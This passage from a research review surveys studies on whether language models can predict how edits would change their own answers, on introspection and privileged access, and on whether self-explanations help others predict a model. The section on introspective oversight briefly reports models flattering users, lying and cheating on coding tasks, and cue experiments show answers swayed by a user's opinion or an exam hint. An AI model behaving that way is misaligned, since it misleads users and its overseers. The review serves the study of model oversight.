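Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, and no apparent benefit from reasoning before answering. When asked for minimal edits, o3 had the highest validity on house prices, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income, and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on heart disease. Gemma-2-27B, the smallest of the open-weight models, matched o3 on income. These results seem to conflict with the strong effect of model size that Kalyvas and colleagues found on text.

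The two studies measured different things, though. Kalyvas and colleagues could not measure how far an edit was from the nearest one that would have worked. Even on text, model size had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with how close the edits stayed to the original, far below its correlation with the flip rate. With the plain request, which is closer to a flip-rate test, most of Mayne and colleagues' models already scored close to 100%, so a better model had almost no room to improve.

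The studies also tested models of different sizes. Most of the improvement on text came among models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but the open-weight models Mayne and colleagues tested all had at least 27 billion.

Both findings may have the same explanation, though this is only conjecture. A model may need a certain level of competence to follow the request and write a coherent edit, and a larger model would be more likely to reach that level. Beyond it, making small edits that work would depend on the model knowing where its own answer changes, and general ability may add little to that. General knowledge would also help more with film reviews than with house prices, where it doesn't show the house size at which this particular model's answer changes.

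A later study of 18 models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), fits this idea. It measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to similar inputs. The benefit rose with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that the relationship with size breaks down past a modest level of capability. They tested ordinary explanations rather than edits, so their results support the conjecture only indirectly. A more direct test would run the ten models from the text study, including those with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the house-price table. If the conjecture is right, validity with the plain request should rise steeply with size and then level off, while exact hits with the minimal request should stay low even for the largest models.

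## Why models misjudge their own answers and what training changes

To write a small edit that works, a model has to predict how it would answer the edited input, which Mayne and colleagues call self-prediction. To find the edit, the model might use information about where its decision boundary lies, or it might generate several candidates, predict its answer to each and keep the smallest one that works.

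### What one model wrote while editing

Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of self-prediction in 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B working on the house-price table. The model did not explicitly predict its own answer in any of them. Although the request asked about "your answer", the model often wrote about the boundary of an external model that it could not examine, and it relied on general statements such as "More bathrooms usually mean a higher price".

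Thirty traces from one model are weak evidence, and researchers disagree about how well such traces reflect the computation behind an answer. A model could also predict its own answer without writing the prediction down.

The researchers then used a six-step prompt to have the same model predict its own behavior. The model had to propose an edit, imagine seeing the edited house in a new conversation and predict its answer. If the predicted answer was the target, it had to try a smaller edit, and if not, a larger one. After at least five candidates, it had to pick the smallest edit that it expected to work. The researchers also warned the model in the prompt that an independent instance of it would judge the result.

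Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, about 30 more of the 1,600 houses, and the valid edits overshot slightly more than before. The model now wrote predictions about itself, but they were often wrong, and most of its remarks were still about house prices in general. In the paper's example, it starts from a house of 10,000 square feet, takes off 500, predicts that its answer would now be "below", and stops. It tests one prediction instead of five, and a model with no information about its boundary might also choose a one-step change in area.

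Mayne and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting their own behavior because nothing in their training rewards it. Pre-training rewards knowledge of the outside world, and the later stages reward good answers, but no stage rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. If this is right, a better prompt cannot bring out an ability the model never acquired, but training on self-prediction should help. They did not train any models to test this hypothesis, and they left open whether the limitation is fundamental.

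*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict properties of answers they had not yet given, such as whether the next number they would write in a sequence would be even. Before training, the models were about as accurate as if they had always guessed the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. So models can learn some self-prediction, at least for simple facts about short answers. Predicting the effect of a counterfactual edit requires more, because the model has to know how its answer depends on the details of the input.

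### Training on the outcomes of real edits

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on this kind of dependence. Their research was part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic and used a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and ChatGPT, many times each.
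2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out a surprising behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It repeats this with different edits until it has isolated a likely cause.
4. Another model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a value from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. With the names `upper` and `lower`, it appeared 57% of the time. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. Gemma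 apparently treated the two numbers as the ends of a range because of the parameter names.

Each of these experiments can become a training question. The model receives its original response and a proposed edit, and must predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by 15 points or less. Karvonen and colleagues discard edits with effects in between. The "no" cases are hard to spot because the agent only tried edits that looked promising. The labels come from rerunning the model, so they are correct even if the agent's theory is wrong.

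The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000. Opus had investigated the smaller model, so any improvement in that model might have come from Opus's greater ability. The larger model investigated itself, so that explanation doesn't apply to it.

They then tested both models on a task the training had not targeted. Each model had answered a question containing a planted cue and had to say whether removing the cue would change its answer. In one test, the cue was the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In the other, it was a hint in a multiple-choice exam question, for example that a Stanford professor favoured option B. The correct answer was "yes" in half the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the published rates of correct and mistaken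 "yes" answers. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions from the transcript alone.

| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50 | 65 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59 | 72 | 80 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to almost everything and the larger model answered "no" to almost everything. Training improved both models on both tests, though by very different amounts. The larger model still answered "yes" too rarely, and identified only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had influenced its answer. Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on transcripts from a different source, where they did about as well as Opus.

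These gains suggest that a lack of relevant training is part of the problem. They do not show that a trained model could write small edits that work, because the model only had to judge edits that someone else had proposed. The researchers had also removed the borderline cases, and a minimal edit is almost by definition borderline.

Training models to identify the cause themselves was less successful. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, including edits that would demonstrate each cause. They then asked the models to explain their answers to the questions with planted cues, and checked whether each explanation attributed the answer to the cue only when the cue had affected it. The larger model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus's 0.64, but the smaller model did not improve.

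The smaller model learned to mention the user's opinion but not to tell when it had affected the answer. Before training, it almost never cited the opinion as an influence. Afterwards, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of the cases where it had not. Measuring only how often the model cited the opinion would make the training look very successful.

When an investigation had found a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, all the models trained on explanations also became better at naming it. Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test.

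### Whether a model can predict itself better than another model can

A model that learns to predict its own behaviour might be using information about its internal state, or it might have learned only what any model could learn from the same examples. To distinguish these possibilities, Binder and colleagues train two models, A and B, on the same records of A's behaviour. If A then predicts A's behaviour in new cases better than B does, A probably has information that the records do not contain. This advantage is called privileged access.

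In their experiments, models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models did. Llama-3.1-70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions about itself shifted to match, even though this training included no facts about its new behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out internally what it would answer and then reporting the requested property of that answer. But the models struggled to make predictions about long outputs, such as a story they would write.

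Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on CHIVE questions and found no privileged access. They trained one copy each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and another copy of each on questions about Llama. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen predicted its own, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. All four trained models came close to or matched Opus, which had no training on either model's behaviour.

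Another experiment in the same paper tested whether a model's internal activity contains readable information about how edits change its behaviour. The researchers gave Opus three tools that translate some of this activity into words or labelled features, and asked it to predict how edits would affect Gemma-3-27B. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The activity may not contain this causal information, in which case a model would have little to introspect on, or current tools may fail to find it.

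Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same pair of models. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained both models to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. Qwen scored 87.0 and Llama 70.5 at predicting whether the answer would change, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed changes and false alarms. Without training, Qwen scored 44.4. Qwen's full prediction, including any new answer, was right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama's.

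Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, and note that Binder and colleagues also found none when they used hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Alternatively, CHIVE's questions may be so varied that the models were still learning Qwen's general habits and needed more data before any private information could help.

The length of the answers might matter too. When Qwen predicts its answer to a multiple-choice question without the hint, that answer is one letter, which it may be able to work out internally first. If Llama does the same, it gets its own answer, which may differ from Qwen's. In CHIVE, models predict how an edit would affect long responses, which they can hardly work through before giving a one-word reply. This would fit models' difficulty with long outputs in the 2024 experiments, but it does not explain why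 those experiments found no advantage with hints.

A model's advantage at predicting itself may also come from similarity. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, so a close relative did just as well as the model itself. They conclude that a model explains another better the more alike their internal activity is. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports this failure after controlling for how similar two models' predictions are.

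The newest evidence is more favourable to privileged access. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained, partly with the CHIVE method, to answer questions about its ordinary responses in a separate "observer" role. In the main tests, the observer had to detect misbehaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data.

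That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of being the same model. The two trained outsiders are a weak baseline, because an outside model with none of this training scored much higher, 0.828, just by reading the transcripts. The task also mostly involved recognising what the model had already done rather than predicting the effect of an edit. The paper notes that the observer may only have learned to model the assistant's behaviour, as any predictor would.

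For counterfactual edits, then, there is still no good evidence that the model itself is the best one to ask.

### Explanations that help someone else predict the model

A model might be bad at writing edits and still give explanations that help people understand it. If its explanation for rejecting a loan is that the applicant's income was unstable, a reader may correctly guess how it would treat an applicant with a permanent job, even if the model could not identify the exact income that would have been enough. Counterfactual simulatability measures this. Readers see an input and the model's answer, and try to predict its answer to an altered input. The explanation is useful if they predict better with it than without it.

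Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to 50 of these questions and asked them to predict its answers to related ones. There were seven types of related question, including some that replaced a key word and some that added a relevant fact.

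The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 (100 for each of the seven types), a gain that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by six points on questions with an added fact but fell by two on questions written by GPT-3.5. Yet the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

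Explanations seemed to help far more when language models made the predictions, raising average accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But much of the improvement came from fewer refusals. The models could decline to guess, which the human volunteers could not, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as a wrong answer.

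In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo was given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation and predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had also written.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 57% | 91% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | 48% | 81% |

The headline gain is 33 points, but the predictor's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only four. If it had tossed a coin instead of refusing, the overall gain would have been about 16 points, so the explanations did help this predictor, but only by about half the headline figure.

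Karvonen and colleagues also measured simulatability, using the open-ended explanations from their two Qwen models. Five models of different strengths, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the explanations. The Qwen models' explanations from before training did not improve the predictions. Their explanations from after training helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to name specific edits and describe their effects confidently, but they were often wrong. Strong predictors could already do well from the transcript alone, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

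This result is less favourable than that of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that explanations did help other models predict the answers. Karvonen and colleagues think the tasks may account for the difference. The 2026 study used classification decisions about simple tables, whereas CHIVE targets unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. A model's explanations may help less with strange behaviour, which people actually need explained, than with behaviour they would expect.
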